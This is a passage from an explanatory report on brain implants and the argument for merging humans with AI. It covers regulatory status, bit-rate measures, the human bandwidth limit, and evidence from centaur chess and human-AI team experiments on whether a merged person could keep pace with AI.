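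In Harrell's tests, whether his neural cursor outperformed an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, depended on the screen layout. On a grid of 196 small squares, he reached 2.90 bits per second with the neural cursor and only 0.80 with the eye tracker. On a grid of 36 larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 bits per second compared with 1.67 for the neural cursor.

Neuralink has also tried a cursor that jumps straight to the object the decoder infers the person wants to select. This is a small departure from imitating a hand and mouse, and perhaps the most interesting of the October results, because an interface designed for brain control might eventually work better than a hand.

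Paradromics claims the highest speed, more than 200 bits per second, which it says is 10 to 20 times what BrainGate or Neuralink have demonstrated in trials. But the company obtained that figure by playing sequences of tones to sheep and decoding which tones they had heard. The test measures how much information the electrodes can pick up from a brain hearing sounds, which may be far more than a person can deliberately send. Paradromics implanted its first human participant, a Michigan woman with a motor neuron disease, in June 2026. It announced in September that she had chosen her own words in live conversation and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

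### What regulators have allowed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first let Neuralink test its implant in people in May 2023. It granted an investigational device exemption, which allows a company to use an unapproved device in a clinical study. STAT's *Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans* (2023) cites an FDA spokesperson confirming the decision. The neurotechnology strategist JoJo Platt told STAT that Neuralink was "almost two decades behind" in putting a device into a person, and BrainGate had been running studies since 2004.

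On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed a larger step, a pivotal trial called LINK. The word "approval" in headlines such as Dent's (2026) *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* is easy to misread, because the FDA approved only the trial. The implant remains experimental, and no doctor can prescribe it.

The 30 or more existing participants joined early feasibility studies, which try out a device in a few people and help engineers improve it. A pivotal trial collects the evidence of safety and effectiveness that a company needs before it can ask to sell the device. LINK will recruit American adults severely paralysed by ALS. According to Unwire.hk, they must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable carer, and should expect to take part for about 24 months. The trial will test whether they can control digital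 devices by thought and whether this makes them more independent. Neuralink has not announced how many people it will enrol or at which hospitals.

Even if the trial goes well, Neuralink will have to apply for premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk devices. Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* (2026) stresses that success would not automatically bring permission to sell, and notes that the implant doesn't cure ALS or restore natural movement or speech. The FDA gave Neuralink's speech system a "breakthrough device" designation in May 2025. That status helps promising devices through development and review but is not a finding that they work.

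The FDA has cleared a more modest device from a competitor, Precision Neuroscience. The device is a film of 1,024 electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain, and surgeons may use it for up to 30 days to map brain activity. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience* describes the clearance as a source of revenue and data while the company works toward its ultimate goal, an implant for people with severe paralysis.

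China has gone further and approved an implant for sale, though the device does a simpler job than decoding speech. In March 2026 the country's National Medical Products Administration approved NEO, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, for people whose hands are paralysed by a spinal cord injury in the neck. NEO's electrodes sit outside the brain's protective membrane, and Chip.pl calls the system semi-invasive. When the user tries to grasp something, the decoder triggers an air-powered glove that closes the hand.

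### Writing to the brain

The implants described so far read signals from the brain. An implant that supplies thoughts or perceptions must send signals into the nervous system, and engineers know much less about which signals to send. The successes have been sensory, such as cochlear implants, which have stimulated the hearing nerve for decades and give many deaf people useful hearing.

The PRIMA implant does something similar for the sight of people who have lost their central vision to advanced macular degeneration, a disease that kills the light-sensitive cells of the retina but spares many of the cells behind them. A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the image into the eye as near-infrared light. A chip two millimetres wide under the retina turns that light into small currents that stimulate the surviving cells. Holz and colleagues (2025), in *Subretinal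 Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested 32 of their 38 participants a year after surgery. With the system, 26 of them could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before surgery.

Participants using PRIMA could magnify the camera image, so the zoom explains part of their improvement. Nineteen people had serious adverse events, most of them within two months of the operation. The chip has 378 pixels, while Moravec counted a million output fibres in a natural retina. The image PRIMA produces is coarse, colourless and far from ordinary sight, but people who could barely read before can learn to read with it.

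Neuralink plans a device called Blindsight that would bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex. Unlike PRIMA, it could in principle help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. Clubic described it as a very ambitious project still in development. Its engineers face the wiring problem that Vinge foresaw for a link to the optic nerve.

Improving memory is closer to what advocates of merging have in mind. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, to locate their seizures. The patients saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in the next part when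 a patient remembered correctly, and built a mathematical model of that relationship for each patient. When the patient looked at a new picture, they used the model to calculate the activity that should follow in the second part and stimulated it with that pattern. Memory performance rose by 35 to 37 per cent over the patients' own baseline.

The details of the stimulation seem to matter. *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) reported that stimulation without a pattern drawn from the patient's own activity made memory worse. Later work on the prosthesis was less encouraging than the first result. Roeder and colleagues (2024) stimulated the hippocampus with patterns for particular categories of picture, such as animals or tools. Performance changed in roughly a fifth of cases, sometimes for the worse. The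 figure was nearly 40 per cent in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

None of these experiments implanted a new fact in anyone's memory. Hampson's patients saw the picture normally, and the stimulation helped them retain it. To make an AI's answer come to mind like a memory, the implant imagined earlier would have to translate arbitrary information into a person's own neural code, which is much harder than strengthening a pattern the brain is already producing.

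### Ultrasound and molecules

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to connect with the brain without placing electrodes in it. In January 2026 it announced about $250 million in funding from OpenAI and other investors. Its founders said they would use molecules to connect with neurons, and send and receive information by methods that reach deep into tissue, such as ultrasound.

Ultrasound can already read the brain indirectly. Active neurons draw more blood, and a scanner can detect the change from the echoes of its pulses. In *Single-trial decoding of movement intentions using functional ultrasound neuroimaging* (2021), researchers including two of the company's founders, Sumner Norman and Mikhail Shapiro, used this method to predict the movements monkeys were about to make. But blood flow changes over seconds, while a spike lasts about a millisecond. The skull also weakens ultrasound,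 so the researchers had to scan through an opening in the bone.

Molecules might let ultrasound track neurons directly instead of the blood around them. Shapiro's laboratory has engineered cells to produce gas vesicles, tiny hollow protein shells that scatter ultrasound. Researchers would still have to deliver the genes safely into human neurons, make the shells' echo change whenever the cell fires, and show that the signal is fast and clear enough to decode. Merge Labs, like Subsense with its inhaled particles, has a plausible reason for wanting to avoid brain surgery, but it is still far from competing with electrodes.

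### Enhancement

No published study has shown that an implant made a healthy person better at thinking. Researchers have had little chance to find out, since opening a healthy person's skull carries risks that only a large benefit could justify. The companies' ambitions go beyond their trials. Paradromics says its platform is meant to "restore and enhance human capabilities", but its study enrols people who have trouble speaking.

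Neuralink compares its cursor record with able-bodied performance. If the comparison is right, a paralysed person with the implant can select targets on a screen faster than most people can with a mouse. This may look like enhancement, but it would exceed normal ability only in one narrow task. It would not improve the person's memory or reasoning, and a healthy person might gain little from surgery that made pointing slightly faster. Similarly, Harrell's implant gets his words to his colleagues, but he had the knowledge and judgement behind them before the operation.

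The memory prosthesis is the strongest candidate for an implant that has improved thinking itself. When it worked, patients remembered more because their own brains functioned differently, which Erler and Müller require of an enhancement. It also comes unusually close to a merger, because a computer model calculated activity that the hippocampus would normally produce alone. But epilepsy often damages memory, and the researchers compared patients' scores with their own earlier ones, so an increase of a third might only bring a weak memory up to normal. To show that the device enhances memory, researchers would have to test it in people with healthy memories, over weeks and outside a hospital, on a harder task than recognising a picture.

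## Whether a faster link would make people more capable

Musk's case for merging is mainly about speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that people "have a bandwidth problem", because communicating through one's fingers is "just too slow". On this view, slow output separates people from machines. Machines don't need to talk at a human pace. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a demonstration from early 2025 in which two AI voice agents were speaking English to each other. Once each had confirmed that the other was also an AI, they switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

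In 2023 Musk also discussed raising the bandwidth between people, or between people and machines, by a factor of 1,000 or more, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023). On 30 October 2026 he posted that the output of Telepathy, Neuralink's first product, will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as quoted by El Español. NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* calls this a long-term ambition, and the product is still well short of it. Neuralink claims 75 words a minute for one participant, less than half the 160 that Zheng and Meister give for comfortable narration.

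A faster link made Casey Harrell more capable because his illness had left him able to communicate fewer than seven words a minute. Musk's claim also covers people who can already talk and type. They would gain much less if something other than the speed of their output limits what they can do.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, choosing one of eight takes three, and choosing one of N takes log₂ N. The bit rate is the information a person gets across per second, corrected for errors. In a typical cursor test, a person selects squares on a grid as the computer highlights them, and the score is:

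bit rate = log₂(number of targets) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

Suppose a woman with an implant makes 50 correct selections and two wrong ones in a minute, on a grid of 36 squares. Subtracting the wrong selections from the correct ones leaves 48 in 60 seconds, or 0.8 a second. Each selection conveys log₂ 36, or about 5.17, bits, so her bit rate is about 4.1 bits per second.

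Subtracting wrong selections from correct ones roughly accounts for the fact that someone who picks a wrong letter has to make another selection to delete it. *Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models* uses a more elaborate formula, which calculates how much each selection reveals about the intended letter at a given accuracy. With 36 options and 90 per cent accuracy, this formula gives 4.2 bits per selection and subtraction gives 4.1. At 50 per cent accuracy, the formula gives 1.6 bits and subtraction gives zero, so two laboratories using different methods could report quite different scores for the same poor performance.

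The score also depends on how finely the designers divide the screen. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct selection is worth 10 bits, so someone could match Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second with just over one net selection a second. Picking letters at that pace would produce about 14 words a minute, though larger keys would probably allow a faster pace. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people using an ordinary mouse reached about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. That test scored each movement by its difficulty, not by the number of squares on a grid, so its results don't confirm Neuralink's claim that its record-holder beats most able-bodied people.

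For language, researchers often start from an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries only about one bit per character because readers can guess much of what comes next. At five characters a word, someone typing 120 words a minute produces 10 characters, or about 10 bits, per second. By the same calculation, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about 4.7 bits per second, and Neuralink's 75 come to about 6.3.

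By these figures, the cursor record carries nearly twice as much information as Neuralink's fastest speech, yet speech is far better for conversation. The cursor score treats every square as equally likely, while Shannon's estimate excludes whatever a reader could have guessed. Bit rates from different tasks are therefore a poor guide to which device would help a person more.

### What the 200 bits per second measure

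Paradromics's benchmark of more than 200 bits per second comes from a test in which sheep listened to tones. If it were a rate of English, it would equal 2,400 words a minute. But the sheep had no message to send and selected nothing, so the result cannot show how fast a person could express anything.

The benchmark does show what the hardware can pick up. Paradromics reports that the device reached this rate with 420 electrodes and a delay of 56 milliseconds between the brain activity and the decoded result. Even with a delay of only six milliseconds, the rate stayed above 100 bits per second. The rate fell when the company's scientists left out electrodes at random, and it had not levelled off at 420, which suggests that more electrodes would collect more information. Paradromics warns that performance on the benchmark "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

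In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why the amount a device records can grow much faster than the amount a person communicates. A decoder can distinguish only some of the recorded activity, and the person must then recognise and confirm the part of its output that they want to express. Several words may be active in someone's brain while they decide which one to say. A better decoder might detect all of them and give the person more to reject. Jiang accepts that prediction can bring gains, for instance by completing a word before the person has finished selecting it, but expects these gains to level off.

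Recording a lot of brain data is worthwhile even if people send little. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Paradromics's chief executive, Matt Angle, compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number takes only eight bits per character to send. He points out that if human behaviour carries less than 100 bits per second, a perfect interface to the whole brain could transmit everything a person wants to do over a telephone modem from 1959. Paradromics has the highest benchmark, but Angle doesn't present it as the speed at which people could communicate.

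### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements of human performance from most of a century and found rates clustered around 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, they count which key is hit but not how hard, because force doesn't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

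Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow. Zheng and Meister tested this by looking at feats of memory, which require little movement, and found that people were not much faster at them. In one event, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a competitor who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in almost 18 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about five bits per second.

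The senses gather about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. Zheng and Meister estimate that one of the eye's colour-sensing cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has about six million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Neuroscientists have no accepted explanation for the gap. It may exist partly because the senses work in parallel, while people think deliberately about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

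From this, Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any interface, so he "could just use a telephone". They think people overestimate how fast their minds work because they could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second and feel as if they could do them all at once. Neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around the limit.

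The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech in 17 languages at 39 but listening to English at 13, probably because the two calculations remove different amounts of what a listener could predict. The evidence is therefore consistent with an interface several times faster than typing, but not with a thousandfold increase, unless people have a much faster stream of thought that no existing task has detected. Jiang calls that an open empirical question, since all the measurements come from people acting through their natural bodies. The cube and card results make such a stream less likely, but those tasks involve memorising rather than composing new ideas.

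The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have published a reply arguing, as Xie and Alanwar summarise it, that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. In their view, controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Someone walking over rough ground, for example, adjusts many muscles without choosing each adjustment.

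Zheng and Meister had considered unconscious processing, but mainly in perception. They used the example of kittens reared among vertical stripes, whose visual systems needed to learn only about two bits to adapt to the unusual range of angles. This does not answer an objection about movement. Angle calculates that describing the posture of just 14 groups of joints, with ten possible positions each, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second.

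The reply gives engineers a good reason to build fast interfaces for robotic arms and exoskeletons, which a person could then control continuously instead of through a few commands. It supports Musk's argument much less, because explaining a problem to an AI is a conscious task, and Sauerbrei had earlier called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

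### Bostrom's objections

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises related doubts about whether brain implants could make people superintelligent. He observes that people can already take in information very quickly. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, and the visual cortex specialises in interpreting them. A person can read an AI's answer or study its diagram without surgery.

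Bostrom then argues that the brain's own processing is the limit. Sending more data into the brain would do little for thinking or learning unless the neural machinery that makes sense of the data improved too. That machinery is almost the whole brain, so upgrading it would amount to building a human-level AI, which wouldn't need to be inside a skull. An advocate might reply that the brain would gradually learn to use a new input, as an infant learns to see. Bostrom answers that engineers could then present the same patterns to the eyes or ears, and the brain could learn from those. Angle agrees on the main point, that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

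These objections are mostly about input, whereas Musk complains about output. But the point about processing also applies to output, because a faster way to send sentences helps only someone who has already composed them.

Bostrom's other objection is that brains share no common code. Computers can exchange files because programmers have agreed on formats, while each brain develops its own way of representing a concept through experience. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* describes a 2014 experiment that got around this with an invented code. A person in Thiruvananthapuram, India, used brain signals to produce the bits for the word "hola", five for each letter, and the message contained seven copies of those 20 bits. A computer emailed them to Strasbourg, where a robot delivered them to another person as magnetic pulses to the head. The system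 transmitted the word's spelling, much as Morse code would, but not what the word meant to the sender.

The objection is weaker now than it was in 2014. Xie and Alanwar describe research that found a common structure in the brain activity of English, Chinese and French speakers as they heard the same story. Neuralink's transfer of a model between two participants suggests that signals for movement also have much in common. Software might learn to translate between brains that have no shared code. But people's ordinary concepts vary. Another study that Xie and Alanwar cite found between five and 13 distinct meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that others meant the same thing. A translator would also have to write the concept into the second brain, which is much harder than recognising it in the first.

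### What words carry badly

Proponents' best reply is that some things are hard to put into words at any speed. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a mugging victim who can picture the attacker clearly but needs a long time to describe the face to a sketch artist. An interface that sent the picture directly could be a real advance, even though the neuroscientist Lee Miller told the magazine it was "folly" to expect wires between two people to do better than speech.

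Describing a face can damage the memory of it. Xie and Alanwar report that when 22 laboratories asked people to describe a face 20 minutes after seeing it in a video, correct identifications fell by 16 percentage points. They fell by only four points when people described the face immediately. An implant that captured the image before the person had to describe it might avoid this harm.

However, the witness may not have a complete picture to send. Zheng and Meister point out that a whole scene feels sharp even though people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, and a remembered face may also feel more detailed than it is. The interface would then transmit something vague, or the decoder would fill the gaps with plausible features, as Harrell's language model sometimes fills them with plausible English. An invented feature could lead the police to the wrong person. A simpler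 way to avoid words may be for an AI to draw a series of faces on a screen while the witness keeps choosing the closest one.

MIT Technology Review also mentions Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins conjoined at the head who share part of their brains and can reportedly see through each other's eyes. If they can, brains can exchange images directly. But the twins grew up with their connection, which fits Vinge's suspicion that a fast new channel might have to be in place while the brain is forming.

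Intentions may be a more promising case than images. A designer might know how a curve should change but struggle to describe it, and an interface that detected the intended movement could adjust the curve directly. Angle suggests that the brain may hold compact representations, somewhere between raw sensation and final decisions, that would let an interface convey a rich experience with relatively little data. If he is right, a useful interface would need to find the right signals but might not need an especially high bit rate.

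Angle also objects to judging interfaces only by the information a task requires. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe the surroundings aloud to a blind person, since people extract so little from a scene. Angle replies that people who want to see their children's faces won't be satisfied with a description. This is a strong argument for restoring sight, but it is about the value of an experience and doesn't show that an implant would help a sighted person think better.

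### How much time a faster link would save

An office worker typing a 100-word instruction to an AI agent at 40 words a minute would take 150 seconds. Sending it through an interface at 400 words a minute would take 15. If the agent then worked for four hours, the faster link would shorten the whole job by 135 seconds, or about 1 per cent.

If she dictates at 160 words a minute instead of typing, the implant saves her only about 22 seconds. To save even that much, she would have to compose the instruction as fast as the implant could send it, at 400 words a minute. By Shannon's estimate, that is about 33 bits per second, more than three times the typist's rate. The implant also doesn't shorten the time she spends deciding what she wants.

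The faster link matters much more when the agent answers quickly. If the agent takes five seconds, the exchange takes 155 seconds with the keyboard and 20 with the interface, a saving of 87 per cent. Someone who makes hundreds of small corrections to a drawing could notice a large difference, if they could decide on them fast enough.

Musk's bandwidth argument is therefore most convincing for rapid exchanges and least convincing for agents that work alone for hours. Longer jobs may need longer instructions, but even a 1,000-word instruction for the same four-hour job would take 25 minutes to type and two and a half minutes to send over the faster link, which would save about 8 per cent of the total time. The worker would still have to decide what to say and check what the agent produced.

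## Whether a person joined to an AI could keep pace with AI alone

An AI that set its own tasks and checked its own work would not have to wait for the office worker. A merger would therefore keep people competitive only if a person and an AI together were at least as capable as an AI working alone.

### The argument for merging

Musk once reduced the argument to a slogan. In July 2020 he posted "If you can't beat em, join em" and called it Neuralink's mission statement, according to Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

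1. AI will surpass unaided humans at nearly every kind of thinking.
2. People who cannot match AI will lose influence.
3. A person joined to an AI can match an AI working alone.
4. The means of joining will arrive in time.
5. The joined person will still be the one who decides and benefits.

The first two premises concern a danger, and the other three concern merging as a way to avert it. Even if the danger is serious, that is not evidence that merging would work. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with what AI unleashes, but it also acknowledges that nobody knows whether any of the technologies would make that possible.

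The strongest premise is that AI will surpass unaided humans. Machines already outperform people at chess and in many other narrow fields, and they can now carry out long stretches of research. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents review the experiments on people working with generative AI. The agents screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for closer reading, kept 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. An agent built on a different family of models rechecked the data from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. The review shows how much research labour AI can take on, but it doesn't show that AI has better judgement than people, because people designed the review and did only small checks of their own.

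The premise that people will lose influence is plausible but less certain, because they also have influence through votes, property and law. Whether merging becomes possible in time depends on how quickly implants improve, and who decides and benefits depends on who controls them.

A person joined to an AI could do worse than the AI alone, even though the pair has everything the AI has plus a human mind. When the two disagree, someone has to choose between their answers. The person can improve on the AI's answers only by sometimes overruling it, and whenever they do so wrongly, the pair does worse than the AI would have done alone.

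### Human-computer teams in chess

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when computers overtook the best human players. He beat 32 computers at once in 1985 but lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes his idea that people and machines could play as partners and create "the highest level of chess ever played". He tried it in June 1998 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each man could consult a computer, and the match ended 3–3. Players later called these human-computer teams centaurs.

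The most famous centaur victory came in 2005, in an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes a passage in which Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their machines to examine positions deeply. He concluded that a good method for working with a computer could make up for weak chess skills.

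Most players had fallen behind computers long before that. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, reports Kasparov's estimate that by 1977 computers were ahead of all but the top 5 per cent of players. The amateurs' victory therefore gives advocates of merging some encouragement, because it suggests that people who lose to a machine at a task can still improve its results by managing it well.

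This advantage shrank as engines, the programs that choose chess moves, became stronger. In a 2017 tournament open to engines and centaurs, an engine came first and the best centaur came third. One tournament is weak evidence, and Kasparov said that year that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the top machines. But software was also starting to do the operator's job. The operator usually decided which program to follow when programs disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), which describes a system that makes this choice without a person. The system combines up to ten decision-making programs, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone.

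*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary chess, in centaur chess and in tournaments where engines choose every move but people select and tune them. Once engines entered the competition, being good at chess no longer helped. Players gained an edge from being good at working with engines, a skill that was unrelated or even negatively related to chess ability. The engines gave nobody a lasting advantage because they were available to everyone.

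People therefore still made a difference after they stopped choosing the moves. But every competitor in these tournaments combined a person with an AI, so the study doesn't test such a pair against an AI that can select and tune itself.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covered a much wider range of tasks by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. To compare different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A g of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation higher.

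People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The researchers call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and reserve "human-AI synergy" for a combination that beats both the person and the AI. Augmentation is enough to make AI useful to people, but to keep pace with AI, the combination must do at least as well as the AI alone.

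The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

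The likely explanation is that only people who are good at a task know when to trust the AI, and people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. This is a problem for the argument for merging, which starts from the premise that AI will be better than people at nearly everything. The closer that comes to being true, the more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds.

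Combinations looked more promising in creative tasks, such as writing or making images, where they beat the better of the person or the AI alone with a g of 0.19. But this estimate came from only 34 results, and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may have been no gain. There is firmer evidence that combinations did significantly better in creative tasks than in decisions between fixed options, where the g was −0.27.

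Later work mostly supports the main result. The 2026 review, which covered generative AI and an almost entirely new set of papers, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which, before the 2026 review, might have meant that the loss was fading.

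The 2026 review may also explain the creative advantage. People and AI working alone performed about equally well in creative tasks, whereas AI was clearly ahead in decisions. Creative teams may have done better in the earlier experiments because their human members still had something to add. If so, the advantage could disappear as AI improves.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI may help. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned each of them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether it does. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work to some extent compared more favourably with people alone, and with the better of the person or the AI working alone, than teams that did not. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

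These averages are a poor guide to any particular job because results varied greatly. The test of synergy is also slightly too strict, especially when the scores are close, because it uses the higher of two uncertain scores as the standard. Both reviews left out unpublished work, and the 2024 analysis excluded tasks that a person and an AI can do only together. Even so, the experiments don't support the idea that adding a person to a stronger AI generally improves performance.

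According to The Nation (2026), Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The experiments suggest that AI can augment people. But when a tool outperforms its user, an employer can also run it without the user.

### Would an implant change the result?

None of this research tested an AI connected to a brain. An implant could deliver the AI's answer faster, but people in the experiments often did badly because they trusted the AI too much or too little. Someone who can't tell which hotel reviews are fake still couldn't tell when the AI is wrong about them if its answer came through an implant.

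Trusting an AI too much can make people's judgement much worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, and experience only partly protected them. In another study, recruiters with a better AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. An implant whose answers felt like memories could make this worse.

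A person's check on an AI is also less useful when the two share the same sources and assumptions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that their judgements may then be correlated, so their agreement adds little. People who had relied on an implanted AI for years might have few independent opinions left to check it against.

The evidence is less discouraging for an implant that improves a person's own judgement. If it helped people notice more of the AI's mistakes, a person and an AI together might do as well as the teams that classified birds, but such enhancement remains unproven.

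Hyperdimensional suggests that an AI connected to the brain might be able to use tacit knowledge, the many things people know but can't put into words. The pair would then have knowledge that an AI alone lacked, and the team experiments don't count against this possibility. But the advantage might be temporary, because if an AI could learn tacit knowledge from people's brains, a company could copy that knowledge into systems that ran without a human.

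### The speed limit

A person can also slow a human-AI pair down without making any mistakes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, five for human judgement and 95 for the AI's work. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 0.95 hours, but the person still needs five. The project then takes 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times faster. An AI that could also do the person's part 100 times faster would finish in one hour.

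Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the person's share of the original time and s is how many times faster the AI becomes. The speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ h, so if the person takes 5 per cent of the original time, the pair can work at most 20 times faster, even if the AI's part takes no time.

| Person's share of the original time | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
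|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 19.6 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| None | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

An implant that let the person judge twice as fast would cut the project to 3.45 hours, a 29-fold speed-up. But a faster link alone might not shorten most of the five hours the person spends judging.

The calculation assumes that the AI has to wait while the person thinks. A person who sets the goals beforehand, as people do when they tune a chess engine, doesn't slow down the work that follows. Delays that affect both the pair and the AI alone also narrow the relative gap. If the project includes a laboratory experiment that takes 20 hours, the pair finishes in 25.95 hours and the AI alone in 21, so the pair takes about 24 per cent longer instead of about six times as long.

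The person's judgement might also justify the delay. But in the example without the laboratory, the AI alone could do the project five times before the pair finished once, so the person would have to contribute something that the AI couldn't find by trying again. The person is most likely to do this when a mistake is irreversible, or when the AI can't tell which of its attempts succeeded.

### Comparative advantage

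Economists have a well-known reason to think people could remain useful even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or carry out ten inspections, while a person can produce one design or carry out half an inspection. The AI gives up ten designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only two. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in inspections. If the person spends an hour doing half an inspection, the AI saves three minutes, enough to make five more designs.

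This shows that being worse at everything doesn't make a person useless. But an hour of the person's work saves the AI only three minutes. If explaining the job and receiving the result takes the AI longer than that, the gain disappears. And if the owner can cheaply rent three more minutes of computing, the person will earn very little for the hour, perhaps less than it costs to live.

Comparative advantage also gives no particular reason to merge, because the person and the AI can divide the work as separate parties, as countries do when they trade. An implant would help only if it made the arrangement cheaper or the person better at inspections.

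### When people want or need a human

People sometimes want a human to do something even though a machine does it better. TechSpot reports that Magnus Carlsen still tops the chess rating list. Engines play far better than he does, but spectators want to see what people can do. He now promotes a form of chess with randomised starting positions, which makes memorised computer analysis largely useless.

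That gives Carlsen a reason to stay unmerged during a game. If an implanted engine suggested his moves, he would play better, but the audience would no longer get what it came for. The same could be true of athletes and perhaps of friends or priests. In other jobs, such as nursing, patients might want a human presence but not mind if an AI supplied the medical knowledge. A merged nurse could then do better than either a machine or an unaided nurse, but a nurse with an ordinary earpiece might do just as well.

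Laws can also keep people involved. If a law requires a human judge to pass sentence, an AI can't replace the judge. The relevant comparison is then between a judge with AI and a judge without it, and the experiments suggest that AI would help on average. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about settings where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

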